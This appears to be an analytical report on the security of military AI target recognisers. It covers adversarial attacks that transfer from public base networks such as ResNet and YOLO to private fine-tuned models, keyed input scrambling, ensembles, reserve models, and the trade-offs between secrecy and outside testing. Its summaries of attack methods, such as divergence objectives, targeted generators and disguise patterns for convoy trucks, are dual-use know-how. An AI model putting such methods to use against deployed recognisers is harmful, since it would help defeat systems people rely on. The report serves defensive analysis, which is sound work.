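The early layers of an image network respond to edges and textures, and later layers combine these into shapes. These features are useful for almost any picture, so a developer with few labelled images often keeps the layers that detect them and trains only a new last layer. The public network ResNet-50, for example, uses about 23.5 million weights to turn each image into 2,048 numbers. A new last layer that sorts those numbers into 21 classes adds 2,048 × 21 + 21 = 43,029 weights, so the other 99.8% of the finished network's weights are the same as those in the public file.

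Write B for the public base and h for the private layers on top, so that the system computes h(B(x)) for an image x. An attacker who has only B can look for an altered image x′ that maximises

1 − cos(B(x), B(x′))

while keeping every pixel within a set distance of the original. The cosine is 1 when the base's two outputs point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. If the base's output changes enough, most versions of h will give a different answer.

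An attacker can also choose which wrong answer the model gives. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) pick a target picture, such as one of a sheep, and train a generator to alter other images until the base's output for them matches its output for the sheep. If the match is exact, h must give an altered image the same label as the sheep picture, because it receives the same numbers for both.

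A few labelled examples can improve the attack further. *SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) used only the public base and a small set of labelled recordings to attack private models that classify brain signals, and never queried those models. It averaged the base's outputs for each class, then altered each signal so that its output moved away from its own class's average and closer to the others. This consistently worked better than altering signals only to change the base's output. A truck's owner can easily take a few photographs of trucks and fields for the same purpose.

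### From a public base to its private descendants

Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) report the most relevant measurements for aerial surveillance in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*. They retrained the last one to three layers of four public networks to classify aerial photographs by type of scene, such as runway, harbour or forest. To attack these classifiers, they computed a faint pattern that strongly activates 12 chosen features in the public network. They computed it from ordinary photographs, without aerial images or access to the finished classifiers.

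Adding the pattern to the aerial photographs lowered average accuracy from 92% to 18% on one collection, a drop of about 75 points. When the classifier came from a different public network, the drop averaged 39 points and ranged from 21 to 60. (The paper gives an average of 48 because it counts each untested pairing as a fall to zero accuracy.) Knowing which public network the developer had used therefore increased the drop by about 36 points. The pattern was added digitally, never printed, and could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels.

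Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, ran a much larger comparison, with 352 models made from 21 public bases. They found that an attacker who had only the base did at least as well, on average, as one who knew everything about the fine-tuning but lacked the weights. Base attacks also beat a black-box attack that queries the target, but that attack was limited to 10 queries per image. Newer methods often need a few dozen, so this result is weak evidence of which approach is better.

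Retraining every weight offers some protection. Arakelyan and colleagues found that it greatly weakened attacks designed on surrogates fine-tuned from the same base model, though attacks on the base itself still worked well. Surrogates were also less useful against models trained on specialised subjects, such as pet breeds or flower species.

In a more alarming result, Lei and colleagues retrained every weight of six small networks and found that the attack still produced the chosen label 84% to 100% of the time, depending on the network. They attribute this to the base's weights hardly changing during fine-tuning. That is plausible for their experiment, because the old and new tasks both involved small photographs of animals and vehicles. A developer who adapts a network from street photographs to infrared images taken from above would probably have to change the weights more. None of these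 experiments used a military recogniser, so how well full retraining would protect one is still uncertain.

### What armed forces have adopted

Russian developers openly adapt foreign models. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* lists YOLO and the language models Llama, Mistral and Qwen among those they have modified for military use. They run the modified copies on closed networks, which protects those copies but not the originals.

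CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukraine's engineers increasingly use open-source technology. Video from Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 shows the control screen of ArduPilot, a free autopilot. An enemy can read ArduPilot's code to learn how a drone may respond when it loses its radio link, but the code does not reveal how the drone recognises targets. However, KSE Institute (2025) describes Ukrainian firms moving from off-the-shelf parts towards their own designs for communications, navigation and autonomy, so a country that starts with public components may use fewer of them as its industry matures.

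Language models have spread in much the same way. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at an academy of the People's Liberation Army, described ChatBIT, a military assistant they had built on Meta's Llama. Meta's licence forbade military use, but that November the company opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If an army builds on an open-weight model, an enemy can download the original and test which hidden instructions mislead it. The enemy may also be able to buy access to the public version of a commercial model that the army uses.

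### Brochures, tenders and component inventories

Manufacturers reveal technical details when they describe their products to win customers. According to CSIS, Russia's Platform-GNS, a toolkit for building recognition software, uses deep convolutional networks. A version called Avtomat identifies ground targets from the air, exports models in the common ONNX format and runs on the Russian Elbrus and NeuroMatrix processors. The developer also gives the toolkit free to defence companies, military organisations and universities, so an enemy could steal a copy from many places. A tender that requires software to run on a particular computer can reveal similar details before the system is built.

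Other brochures describe how an army updates its models. The Russian drone maker Kronshtadt advertises Mushtra-E, a system that retrains a customer's recognition models on images from the customer's own aircraft. Bondar notes that the customer need not share images or models with anyone else. An enemy that reads this learns that a stolen model may soon be out of date, and that images of its own vehicles may be used in the next round of training.

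Marketing can also mislead an enemy. Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that it had fielded any. An enemy who believed this marketing might have spent money countering a weapon that Kronshtadt may not have fielded.

A component inventory is more reliable because it is meant to be accurate. Software buyers increasingly ask for a "bill of materials" that lists every package in a product. An AI version would add the base model, the datasets and the training tools. The list helps a defender quickly find out whether a newly discovered problem affects a system. Smith and Ingram describe how, in late 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular AI toolkit, and some computers installed it automatically. Researchers also found more than 100 malicious models on the public library Hugging Face in early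 2024. An army without an inventory would have to search every project for such packages and models.

An inventory omits any software that nobody records. An official list of approved software, for example, would probably have omitted AlpineQuest, a hiking app that CSIS reports Russian troops used to plan routes and mark targets. In early 2025 a doctored copy of the app spread through unofficial channels and secretly sent out users' locations, contacts and files.

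Critics object that an inventory also shows attackers where to look. The US telecommunications agency NTIA argued in 2021 that, for ordinary software, attackers can use such a list but do not need one, and that defenders gain more from it. This argument is convincing for hardware, because Ukraine already publishes lists of the parts in Russian drones. It is weaker for the base model, which an enemy may have no other way to identify. Knowing the base model's name made a difference of about 36 points of accuracy in Bai and colleagues' experiment. To fix the weakness, an army has to retrain or replace the network, because a quick software patch would not work.

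An army can keep the inventory without publishing it. Maintenance staff need the software list to check for faulty packages, but few of them need to know the name of the base model or how much it was retrained. The army could protect those two entries as closely as the weights, but checks would then be slower when somebody finds a malicious model in a public library.

### Testing the practitioners' reply

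Practitioners answer that a public base is only part of a system, and that an enemy still lacks the private data, the thresholds and knowledge of the other sensors. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) adds that an attacker has to gather information first, which a defender can often detect. It criticises a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker could make cover-up requests look innocent 100% of the time with complete access logs, but only 25% of the time with partial ones.

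Their argument about detection is less helpful here because it concerns queries to the target, and an enemy can download YOLO and study it in private without querying the target.

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) tested how much secrecy protects a model. They trained 60 models to detect doctored face pictures, using six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They then attacked each detector with images designed on the others, which served as surrogates. When the attacker used a single surrogate without knowing how well it matched the target, the attack worked on average 7% of the time with one method and 20% with another, which supports the practitioners.

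An attacker who can try many surrogates is more likely to succeed. Mamede and colleagues excluded every surrogate that shared the target's architecture or was trained on all of the target's training data, then counted an attack as successful if any remaining version of the image fooled the target. On average, 64% of the images did. That is an upper limit, because the attacker had 60 to 80 versions of each image and the count assumes they always picked one that worked if there was one. The test also let the attacker use the same kind of pretraining as the target, which alone raised success by 9 or 21 percentage points, depending on the method.

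An enemy can try many patterns at once by putting a different one on each truck in a convoy. Suppose 20 trucks each carry a pattern from a different surrogate, and the patterns work as often as a single blind choice did in these tests. On average, between one and four trucks would escape detection, and fewer if printing weakens the patterns. If the enemy can tell which trucks the recogniser missed, it can copy their patterns onto the rest. Otherwise, it has gained little. Private data and an undisclosed architecture therefore protect a recogniser best when the enemy gets little feedback.

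A secret threshold gives less protection, because an attacker can aim for a lower score than necessary. Patches as effective as the ones Woo and Lee printed would cut a car's score from 0.9 to between about 0.18 and 0.31. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would miss the car whether or not the attacker knew the threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, it would sometimes catch the car. The owner could lower the threshold further, but would get more false alarms.

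Additional sensors protect a system even if the enemy learns about them from a wreck or a brochure, because the enemy must still find a disguise that works on all the sensors at once. White paint, for example, may confuse an ordinary camera, but it does not hide a hot engine from an infrared one. Additional sensors therefore depend much less on secrecy than private data or a hidden threshold does.

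## Replacing a secret after it is lost

An army that loses a cipher key issues a new one, and the old key doesn't help the enemy read messages sent afterwards. The United States replaced nearly all of the EP-3's keys within 15 hours of its landing in China. An army that loses a target recogniser can recover as quickly only if some part of the model works like a key.

### What could serve as a key

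A key is short, so an army can distribute it quickly. Its owner picks it at random, so an enemy cannot work it out from other information. It is also easy to replace, and the old key is then useless to the enemy. A recogniser has four plausible candidates for a key.

| Candidate | Short | Random | Cheap to change | Useless to the enemy once changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, often millions of numbers | Only before training | No, a change means retraining and testing | No, they still serve as a surrogate |
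| Training data | No | No | No, somebody has to collect and label new images | No, the new images show the same vehicles |
| Secret transformation of the input | Yes | Yes | The key is, but the network usually needs retraining to match | Largely, in tests on image files |
| Random choices at run time | Nothing to store | Yes | Yes, they change with every image | Nothing to steal, but an attacker can average over them |

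Lost weights are hard to replace mainly because the new ones can't be chosen at random. Any random string of the right length works as a cipher key, but almost no random set of weights recognises trucks. A new model therefore resembles the old one closely enough for attacks to transfer. In the toy recogniser, if the truck's score is 30 above that of the next class, an attack designed on the old weights fails only if fewer than 65% of the weights have the same sign in the new model. The army can't simply choose to make fewer signs match, because both sets of weights have to recognise the same trucks.

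Training data has the same problem. *Beware the Black-Box*, a study of attacks on recent defences, points out that an attacker who has some or all of the data can try to replicate the classifier.

### Shelved models

The simplest way to prepare for a theft is to keep spare models. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach, which they call shelved models, on the same small photographs they had used to measure the value of an attacker's knowledge. The army splits its training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each part and fields one of them. If it learns that an enemy has stolen that model's weights, it replaces the model with a spare.

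Training each model on less data makes it weaker. In the experiment, three models, each trained on a third of the data, kept 10–12% accuracy under a black-box attack, while one model trained on all the data kept 18%. Random guessing would score 10%, because the photographs show ten kinds of object in equal numbers.

An attacker with the weights had reduced the full model to 8%. Shelving therefore lost 6 to 8 percentage points before any theft and gained 2 to 4 points after one. Zhang and colleagues consider it advisable only when a white-box attack is very likely. Even then, they may be overrating it, because a stolen model with the same architecture as its replacement would probably be a better surrogate than the one in their black-box test.

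An army could instead train every spare on all the data, starting each from different random weights. The spares would be more accurate but also more alike. RAND's attacker with the data and the architecture in effect trained such a spare, and attacks built on it cut the target model's accuracy to 10%. Replacing a stolen model with a spare of this kind would therefore raise accuracy under attack by about 2 points.

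Rotation may work better for models that developers have trained on attacked images. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks and found that even the most advanced ones struggled against simple models trained this way. But it also found that how well an attack transfers from a surrogate model to the target depends heavily on whether the two are similarly robust. A stolen model and its successor would be similarly robust if the army trained both in the same way, so this training may protect the new model better against an outsider than against an enemy who holds the old one.

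### Secret transformations of the input

A network can also learn from images that its owner has scrambled with a secret key. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) divide each image into small square blocks and rearrange the numbers inside every block in the same secret order. The network trains only on scrambled images, and the system scrambles each new image with the same key before passing it to the network. Other versions invert or encrypt half the numbers in each block instead of moving them.

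The shortcut that Athalye and colleagues used against earlier cleaning steps does not work here, because a scrambled image looks nothing like the original. AprilPyone and Kiya claimed that their defence was the first to keep accuracy under attacks adapted to it close to accuracy on ordinary images. When images were encrypted in blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, their model scored 92.3% on ordinary small photographs and 91.5% under a standard white-box attack by someone without the key. An adversarially trained model scored 46.4% under the same attack.

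Shuffling reduces accuracy more when the blocks are larger, because a network relies on which pixels are next to each other. An unprotected model scored 95.5%. Shuffling lowered this to 91.8% with blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and to 76.2% with blocks of 16 by 16. The second drop is close to the 20% drop from pixel shuffling in RAND's test. Small blocks still allow plenty of keys. A colour block of 4 by 4 pixels contains 48 numbers, which can be arranged in 48! ways, or about 10⁶¹.

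Later tests showed what an attacker can do who knows the method but not the key. In one, AprilPyone and Kiya assumed that the attacker had also stolen the weights. The attacker starts with a random key, swaps two of its entries, keeps the swap if the model becomes more accurate, and repeats this for ten rounds. Against the version that inverts pixels, attacks designed with the resulting key succeeded 78% of the time. The search can make progress because, unlike with a cipher, results improve as the key gets closer to the correct one. The same search failed against shuffling, where attacks succeeded 4% of the time.

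AprilPyone and Kiya also assumed that the attacker never sees the model's answers to images scrambled with the true key. But a drone scrambles everything its camera sees with that key, so its reactions reveal those answers. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024) gave the attacker this feedback and used Square Attack, which changes random squares of an image and keeps the changes that help. The accuracy of a model with one key fell from 97.7% to 0.4%, slightly below an unprotected model's 0.9%. An enemy rarely gets such clear feedback from drones in flight, but could get it from a captured drone computer that still runs.

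An attack designed on a captured drone might fail against drones with different keys. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) cites evidence that shuffling with different keys can reduce transfer even between models with the same architecture. In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) propose giving each device its own key for this reason. They tested an attacker who trains a surrogate with a guessed key, much like an enemy who has one drone and tries to fool the rest. On a standard set of photographs with 1,000 classes, their best model scored 83.4% on ordinary images and 81.5% under this attack.

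Changing the key requires retraining the network, which took MaungMaung and colleagues about 15 hours on four Nvidia A100 processors for each key. They also tried training under 2% of the weights, which takes 20 hours but only one processor. These models kept between 0.7% and 52% accuracy against the attacker with a guessed key, depending on the block size. The researchers suspect that this partial training does not fully adapt the network to the scrambling. An army therefore needs to check after each key change that the network depends on the new key.

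Re-keying a fleet of 1,000 drones, each with its own key, would take 60,000 processor-hours. If the drones share 20 keys instead, the work falls to 1,200 processor-hours, and one captured drone exposes only 5% of the fleet. This protection weakens as the enemy recovers more wrecks. After 20 wrecks with random keys, the enemy would have on average 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of the keys.

Kiya co-wrote all these studies of keyed models, so outside attackers might do better. The tests also covered only faint changes to image files, and the protection weakened as the changes grew. A key also doesn't protect against some cruder disguises. Shuffling leaves a pure white block unchanged, whatever the key, because all its numbers are equal. The white stripes the Russians painted would therefore reach the network unchanged if they were wide enough to fill whole blocks.

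*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the key, a secret bit for each pixel, outside the recogniser. The method converts each pixel's brightness to a whole number and rounds it to a neighbouring prime, down if the pixel's bit is 0 and up if it is 1, so 38 becomes either 37 or 41. A detector then checks whether the image has similar neighbours in two collections of reference images, one described by the recogniser's internal features and the other by the rounded pixels. A small adversarial change moves the features towards the wrong class but tends to move the rounded pixels much less, and the detector flags the mismatch.

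To change this key, the army would have to round the reference images again and probably refit a small final classifier, but it could leave the recogniser's weights alone. This is closer to changing a cipher's key than retraining the whole network would be. Kaul and colleagues report strong detection even against attackers who adapt to the method, but they published it only in October 2026, so outsiders have had little time to attack it. Their theory also assumes a limit on how much the attacker can change each pixel, and a coat of paint may exceed that limit.

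### Randomised and diverse ensembles

Iijima and colleagues trained four models, each with a different key, and combined them in an ensemble that averaged the outputs of three or all four, chosen at random for every image. The ensemble was 76.5% accurate under Square Attack, but the same four models were only 1.5% accurate without the random choice. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the randomness, which makes the attacker's feedback unreliable.

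This randomness is limited because there are only five ways to choose three or more of the four models. An attacker could repeat each query a few dozen times and average the answers, which the standard Square Attack does not do. Adding a fifth model raises the number of combinations to 16, and in the test it raised accuracy to 80.1%.

Against an attacker who uses gradients, the ensemble also withstands the leak of one key but not two. Its accuracy was 98.2% when no key had leaked, 95.7% after one leak, 27.9% after two and 0.3% after all four. Several keys are useful if different people hold them, but a drone has to carry all four on one computer, so an enemy who can read the computer in a single wreck could get them all.

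Other developers use diverse models without any secret. *Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) combines nine networks, one trained first on ordinary images and eight on attacked ones, and a further component decides how much weight each network gets. It assumes that the attacker knows all the weights and the training procedure. It reports more than 90% accuracy on ordinary images and better resistance to attack than earlier defences of this type. An army using this defence would have no key to replace after a capture. However, computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of networks, so a drone that analyses 30 frames a second with one network would manage about three with nine.

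### War reserve modes

Armed forces already hold back some secrets for brief use. A war reserve mode is a setting, such as a radar's pulse pattern or a radio's sequence of frequencies, that a force avoids in peacetime so the enemy cannot record it and prepare a countermeasure. The enemy can start to study the mode once the force switches it on, so the mode has to stay secret only until then. It remains useful until the enemy adapts.

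An army could likewise keep a second recogniser at a secure site and load it onto drones only for an important operation. Until then, the enemy could not recover the model from a wrecked drone or test decoys against it, though a spy at the developer could still copy it.

A reserve model is harder to trust than a reserve radar mode. Engineers can largely calculate how a radar will behave at a new frequency and check the result in a shielded chamber, but they have no way to calculate how a recogniser will respond to smoke, snow, damaged vehicles or a new paint scheme.

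The army can partly solve this by keeping the reserve model in the building and running it on recordings of real conditions from drones already in service. But those recordings may contain few of the vehicles that the current recogniser misses, because a drone flies on when its recogniser misses a truck. If analysts label only what the current recogniser flagged, the reserve model will learn the same blind spots. Recordings also cannot show how well the reserve model would guide a drone in its final dive, when each decision changes what the camera sees next. To test that, the army needs flights at a closed range, preferably against captured vehicles.

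The reserve model must also differ from the one in service, or patterns designed on the current model may defeat the reserve as soon as it enters service. Because the army has both models, it can check this in advance by computing patterns on the current model and trying them on the reserve, and it can reject the reserve if most of them work. A different type of sensor or separately collected training data should make the two models less alike. The army would have to repeat the check whenever it retrains the reserve on new recordings.

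If the enemy's old patterns fail against a reserve model, the enemy has to develop new ones. A Ukrainian laboratory estimated that an effective countermeasure to a Russian drone takes four to six months to develop, which suggests that a reserve model could stay useful throughout an operation of a few weeks.

### How long an update takes

Zhang and colleagues compare AI with electronic warfare in the Second World War, when both sides regularly defeated each other's radars and radios. They conclude that the advantage goes to the side that reacts faster and estimate how long each step would take after an attack on an AI system.

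| Step | RAND's estimate |
|---|---|
| Detect the attack | Highly variable |
| Develop a software patch, another countermeasure or new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Distribute new software | Hours |
| Train personnel | Weeks |

Detecting an attack depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often staff check the system's work. Suppose 20 trucks a day escape a recogniser because they carry a pattern computed to fool it, and staff review 1% of the footage in which it found nothing. They will see one of these trucks every five days on average, and may at first take it for an ordinary mistake. If the enemy instead saves the pattern for one night and moves 50 trucks, the reviewers have a 61% chance of seeing none of them.

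RAND does not separate retraining from testing. MaungMaung and colleagues' 15 hours suggest that retraining may take little of the total time. Testing takes longer if the army needs new pictures. A model that finds all of 60 trucks in a test probably misses fewer than 5% of such trucks. But the army would need roughly 2,200 trucks in each model's test to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 95% of trucks found by the old model to 93% by the new one. It might have to repeat the test for other seasons and types of terrain.

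The estimate that distribution takes hours assumes the army can reach every device. Someone may have to connect drones in crates near the front to a computer one at a time, and each drone carries the old model until then. Meanwhile, crews could confirm targets themselves if the drone has a radio link.

The closest figure from Ukraine is the two or three months that Russia needs to change a drone again, but it covers whole drones, not models. By RAND's figures, an army that detects an attack within five days and develops a fix in two weeks could field a new model in about three weeks, if crews need no new training. The army can add photographs of the enemy's pattern to the training images, and Zhang and colleagues call protecting a model against one known example "often trivial". It should also test the new model against fresh patterns designed using the old weights, which the enemy may still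 have.

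## Classification and outside scrutiny

Somebody has to look for flaws in a replacement model before an army fields it. Classification slows an enemy looking for those flaws, but it also keeps out researchers who might have reported them. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy because it can give the owner false confidence and tends to weaken designs over time.

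### When disclosure helps the defender

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), the American law professor Peter Swire tried to explain why computer-security experts distrust secrecy while soldiers value it. He compared a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves, which works best if the enemy attacks only once, learns nothing from the attack and cannot warn anyone else. Hackers can attack a commercial firewall thousands of times at almost no cost and share what they learn online, so hidden traps do little to protect it. A defender can restore the surprise by digging new pits between attacks.

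A hidden camera is different because an intruder can walk past it without learning that it is there. In a 2004 version of the model, Swire used a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) notes his conclusion that secrecy greatly helps surveillance. A silent surveillance model is like the camera, but an attack drone's strikes are as visible as the pit.

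The 2004 version also covers how much disclosure helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* lists the four resulting situations.

| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

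Disclosure can help defenders by improving the design or by alerting other users to a problem. Swire concludes that in a military setting it tends to help only attackers, because an army can identify its own units and order them to install a fix. This argument is convincing for distributing fixes but less so for finding flaws, since an army cannot order a fix for a flaw nobody has found. In the 2001 draft, Swire also warns that government agencies have strong incentives to keep too much secret, because they face no competition.

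A recogniser's parts belong in different cells of the table. Publishing its weights would mostly help the enemy. A warning about a flaw in a public base network would help the enemy too, but it might also reach allies and contractors who use the same network and are not under the command of the army that found the flaw.

### Anderson's equivalence argument

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued that under ideal conditions secrecy makes no difference in the long run. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, starts from a model of how software improves as testers find and remove bugs. If bug i causes a failure at rate E_i, the chance that it survives t hours of random testing is e^(−E_i·t). The failure rate from all the remaining bugs is then

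Σ E_i · e^(−E_i·t) ≈ K/t

where K depends on the original quality of the code. Doubling the testing time halves the failure rate.

Now suppose secrecy makes every bug λ times harder to find. If it hinders only attackers, they find bugs at a rate of K/(λt). If it hinders testers equally, their t hours of testing are equivalent to only t/λ hours, and the attackers' rate is K/(λ · t/λ) = K/t, the same as for an open system.

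An army can give its own testers the full design to try to ensure that secrecy hinders only the enemy. But classification also limits how many people can test the system. Suppose K is 1, secrecy makes flaws five times harder for an enemy to find, and an open system would get 10,000 hours of testing.

| System | Hours of testing | Hours an enemy needs to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 10,000 | 10,000 |
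| Classified, with as much testing by people who have the design | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Classified, with a tenth of the testing | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| The same system after the design leaks | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In this model, classification helps only if it slows the enemy by a larger factor than it reduces testing. Systems that have had little testing are also in the most danger if their designs leak.

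The equivalence holds only if there are many independent bugs, people find them at random, and the owner fixes each one immediately. Anderson lists many ways real systems differ from this. For example, the processors that protect bank customers' PINs had been in use for about 20 years when researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, and few people outside the payment industry had studied them. Others soon found many more attacks, which made the technology largely ineffective.

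A recogniser departs from the assumptions in much the same way. Its weaknesses are related, so one method of attack can produce a huge number of misleading images. The developer also cannot remove one weakness in isolation, because retraining changes how the model responds to other images.

Anderson also describes a hypothetical system that resembles neural networks well. It has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one bug and finds it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours finds about 1,000 bugs, and has a 99.9% chance of missing the one the attacker found. Outside testers who report misleading images one at a time would therefore do little to protect a recogniser. They would help more by finding a general method of attack, or by persuading the army not to rely on the recogniser alone.

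### Flaws that outsiders found

Governments have also had ciphers that few outsiders examined, and three cases show how long flaws in them can last.

| System | Introduced | Outsiders report the flaw | Time between | What the outsiders had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | April 1993 | April 1994 | 1 year | A sample card, but not the cipher |
| HALFLOOP-24 | 2017 | 2022 | 5 years | The published military standard |
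| TETRA's TEA1 cipher | 1995 | December 2021 | About 26 years | A radio, from which they extracted the cipher |

Clipper was an American encryption chip designed to let police decrypt calls. At the start of a call, it sent a 128-bit field containing the call's key in a form that the government could decrypt, and the receiving chip would not decrypt the call without a valid field. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that when he worked at AT&T, the NSA gave him a card with a related chip and agreed to let him publish his results.

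Blaze sent the card altered fields, noted which ones it accepted, and found that it checked only 16 bits. A user could therefore try about 2¹⁶ (65,536) random fields until the chip accepted one, and then have a strongly encrypted conversation that the government could not read. Like the attackers who probe an image classifier, Blaze needed only the device's yes-or-no answers. The cipher itself, Skipjack, remained classified until 1998.

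In June 1994, the government replied in NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the trick did not endanger users' privacy. It pointed out that the trick took 28 minutes by Blaze's own figure, which was too slow for a phone call, and said its researchers had known of the weakness and accepted it. If so, the outside test revealed a compromise that insiders had made without telling the public.

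The cipher HALFLOOP-24 protects the messages that military radios exchange to set up a long-distance link, but not the conversation that follows. Its design was public, so the problem was a lack of reviewers. Leander, Rasoolzadeh and Stennes report in *Cryptanalysis of HALFLOOP Block Ciphers* that the cipher's predecessor, SoDark, dated from 1992, and that nearly 30 years passed before a researcher demonstrated weaknesses in SoDark and drew other cryptographers' attention to these radios.

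HALFLOOP-24 combines its secret key with a second value, the tweak, that changes from message to message. In *Breaking HALFLOOP-24*, Dansarie, Derbez and colleagues (2022) found pairs of messages whose differences cancel out matching differences in the tweak, so that about half of the cipher's ten rounds do nothing to separate them. This lets an attacker work backwards to the key from the last few rounds. The attack was far from practical because it required an estimated 541 years of intercepted radio traffic. Leander and colleagues then reduced this to two hours. An owner who dismissed the 2022 attack as impractical would have had little time to replace the cipher.

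TETRA is a European radio standard for police, emergency services, armed forces and infrastructure such as pipelines. Its ciphers were secret, and manufacturers had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see them. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (*All cops are broadcasting*, 2023) bought an ordinary Motorola radio and used a software flaw to take control of it. The ciphers ran inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a kind that could also hold a drone's model. The researchers recovered the environment's decryption key by measuring how long it took to process data they had chosen, and then extracted the ciphers.

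One of the ciphers, TEA1, was advertised as having an 80-bit key but used only 32 bits. An ordinary laptop could find the key in about a minute, according to Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released*. At the same speed, a full 80-bit search would take more than 500 million years. In Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, said export rules had required the weaker key. Manufacturers knew about it, but customers might not have. Murgatroyd also defended obscurity as a way to maintain security. He knew of no attacks on TETRA, though he conceded that an intelligence agency would not announce one.

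Meijer and colleagues think hostile states probably already had TETRA's confidential specification, since spies are not bound by confidentiality agreements. They also found that one of the worst flaws was in the public part of the standard, where anyone could have spotted it. They suspect that the secret ciphers discouraged researchers from studying TETRA. If they are right, classifying one component can reduce scrutiny of the rest of the system.

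In November 2023, ETSI (2023), which publishes the standard, announced that it would release all the ciphers, including new ones it had planned to keep secret. The same researchers later examined an extra layer of encryption that people had recommended as protection against the earlier flaws. They extracted it from another radio and found a variant that cuts a 128-bit key to 56 bits, according to WHY2025 (2025), the programme of a Dutch hacker camp.

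These cases show that a secret design can stay weak for decades without its users knowing. But they can't establish how often secret designs are flawed, because researchers rarely publish a paper about a secret cipher they failed to obtain, and a foreign intelligence service that breaks one keeps quiet.

### Testing by insiders and invited hackers

Armed forces can also get scrutiny without publishing anything. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that between 2012 and 2017 the Pentagon's testers found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapons under development that they tested. Two testers got into one system in an hour and gained full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

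The testers found these flaws despite classification, but their reports often had little effect. One programme had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment. Some officials dismissed the results as unrealistic, and others believed their systems were secure although nobody had assessed them. GAO also reported that classification made it hard for programmes to share what they had learned. A follow-up in 2021 found more testing and better access to experts, but three of the five contracts GAO examined contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them.

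The Pentagon has also paid outsiders to find security flaws. In *Hack the Pentagon*, which ran for about a month in 2016, more than 1,400 people registered to attack five public websites. They found 138 valid, previously unreported flaws. The programme cost about $150,000, or roughly $1,100 per flaw, and half of the total went to the hackers. Ash Carter, then defence secretary, estimated that a conventional security contract would have cost more than $1 million. By March 2024, a permanent programme that lets the public report flaws had received more than 50,000 reports.

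The Air Force has let vetted hackers test equipment more sensitive than public websites. In 2019 it gave seven of them physical access to a device that collects camera and sensor data on the F-15 fighter. The Washington Post reported that in two days they found flaws that could have shut the device down. Some were new, and others were flaws the Air Force had tried to fix after the same group tested the device without touching it. The Air Force learned of these problems without making the design public.

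The Pentagon's AI office has begun similar exercises. In 2024 it offered $24,000 in prizes to people who found bias in a language model. In January 2025 it reported a test in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three language models on two medical tasks and found over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. Neither exercise involved a target recogniser. Participants could probe a chatbot in ordinary language, but outsiders testing a recogniser need suitable images and, for a white-box attack, the weights.

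### Reasons to conceal

A government may gain more from revealing a weapon than from using it by surprise. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long study how states make this choice in peacetime. A weapon can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it, but revealing it lets the enemy prepare a countermeasure. Green and Long argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if the enemy would struggle to counter it, or if the state has others that could do the same job. It has most reason to hide a capability that is unique and easy to counter.

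An enemy who has a target recogniser's weights can usually counter it easily. An army can reveal that its drones find tanks without an operator, and perhaps demonstrate it, while keeping the weights secret. That may deter an enemy from sending tanks forward, though it also gives the enemy reason to start work on disguises. An army that finds a flaw in an enemy's recogniser has good reason to keep quiet, because the enemy could retrain the model. This often weakens arguments for disclosure in war, since the people best placed to find a flaw may be the ones who want to exploit it.

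Concealment is also more attractive when the owner cannot fix a flaw quickly. GAO noted that a weapons programme might be expected to install a security patch within 21 days but need months to test it. Murgatroyd admitted that the amended TETRA standard did not protect radios already in use. The researchers had waited about a year and a half before they published, and some users were still exposed. Anderson describes the security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that disclosure can do net harm if flaws are numerous and unrelated, because a patch then makes a system only slightly harder to attack, while systems without it become trivial to break.

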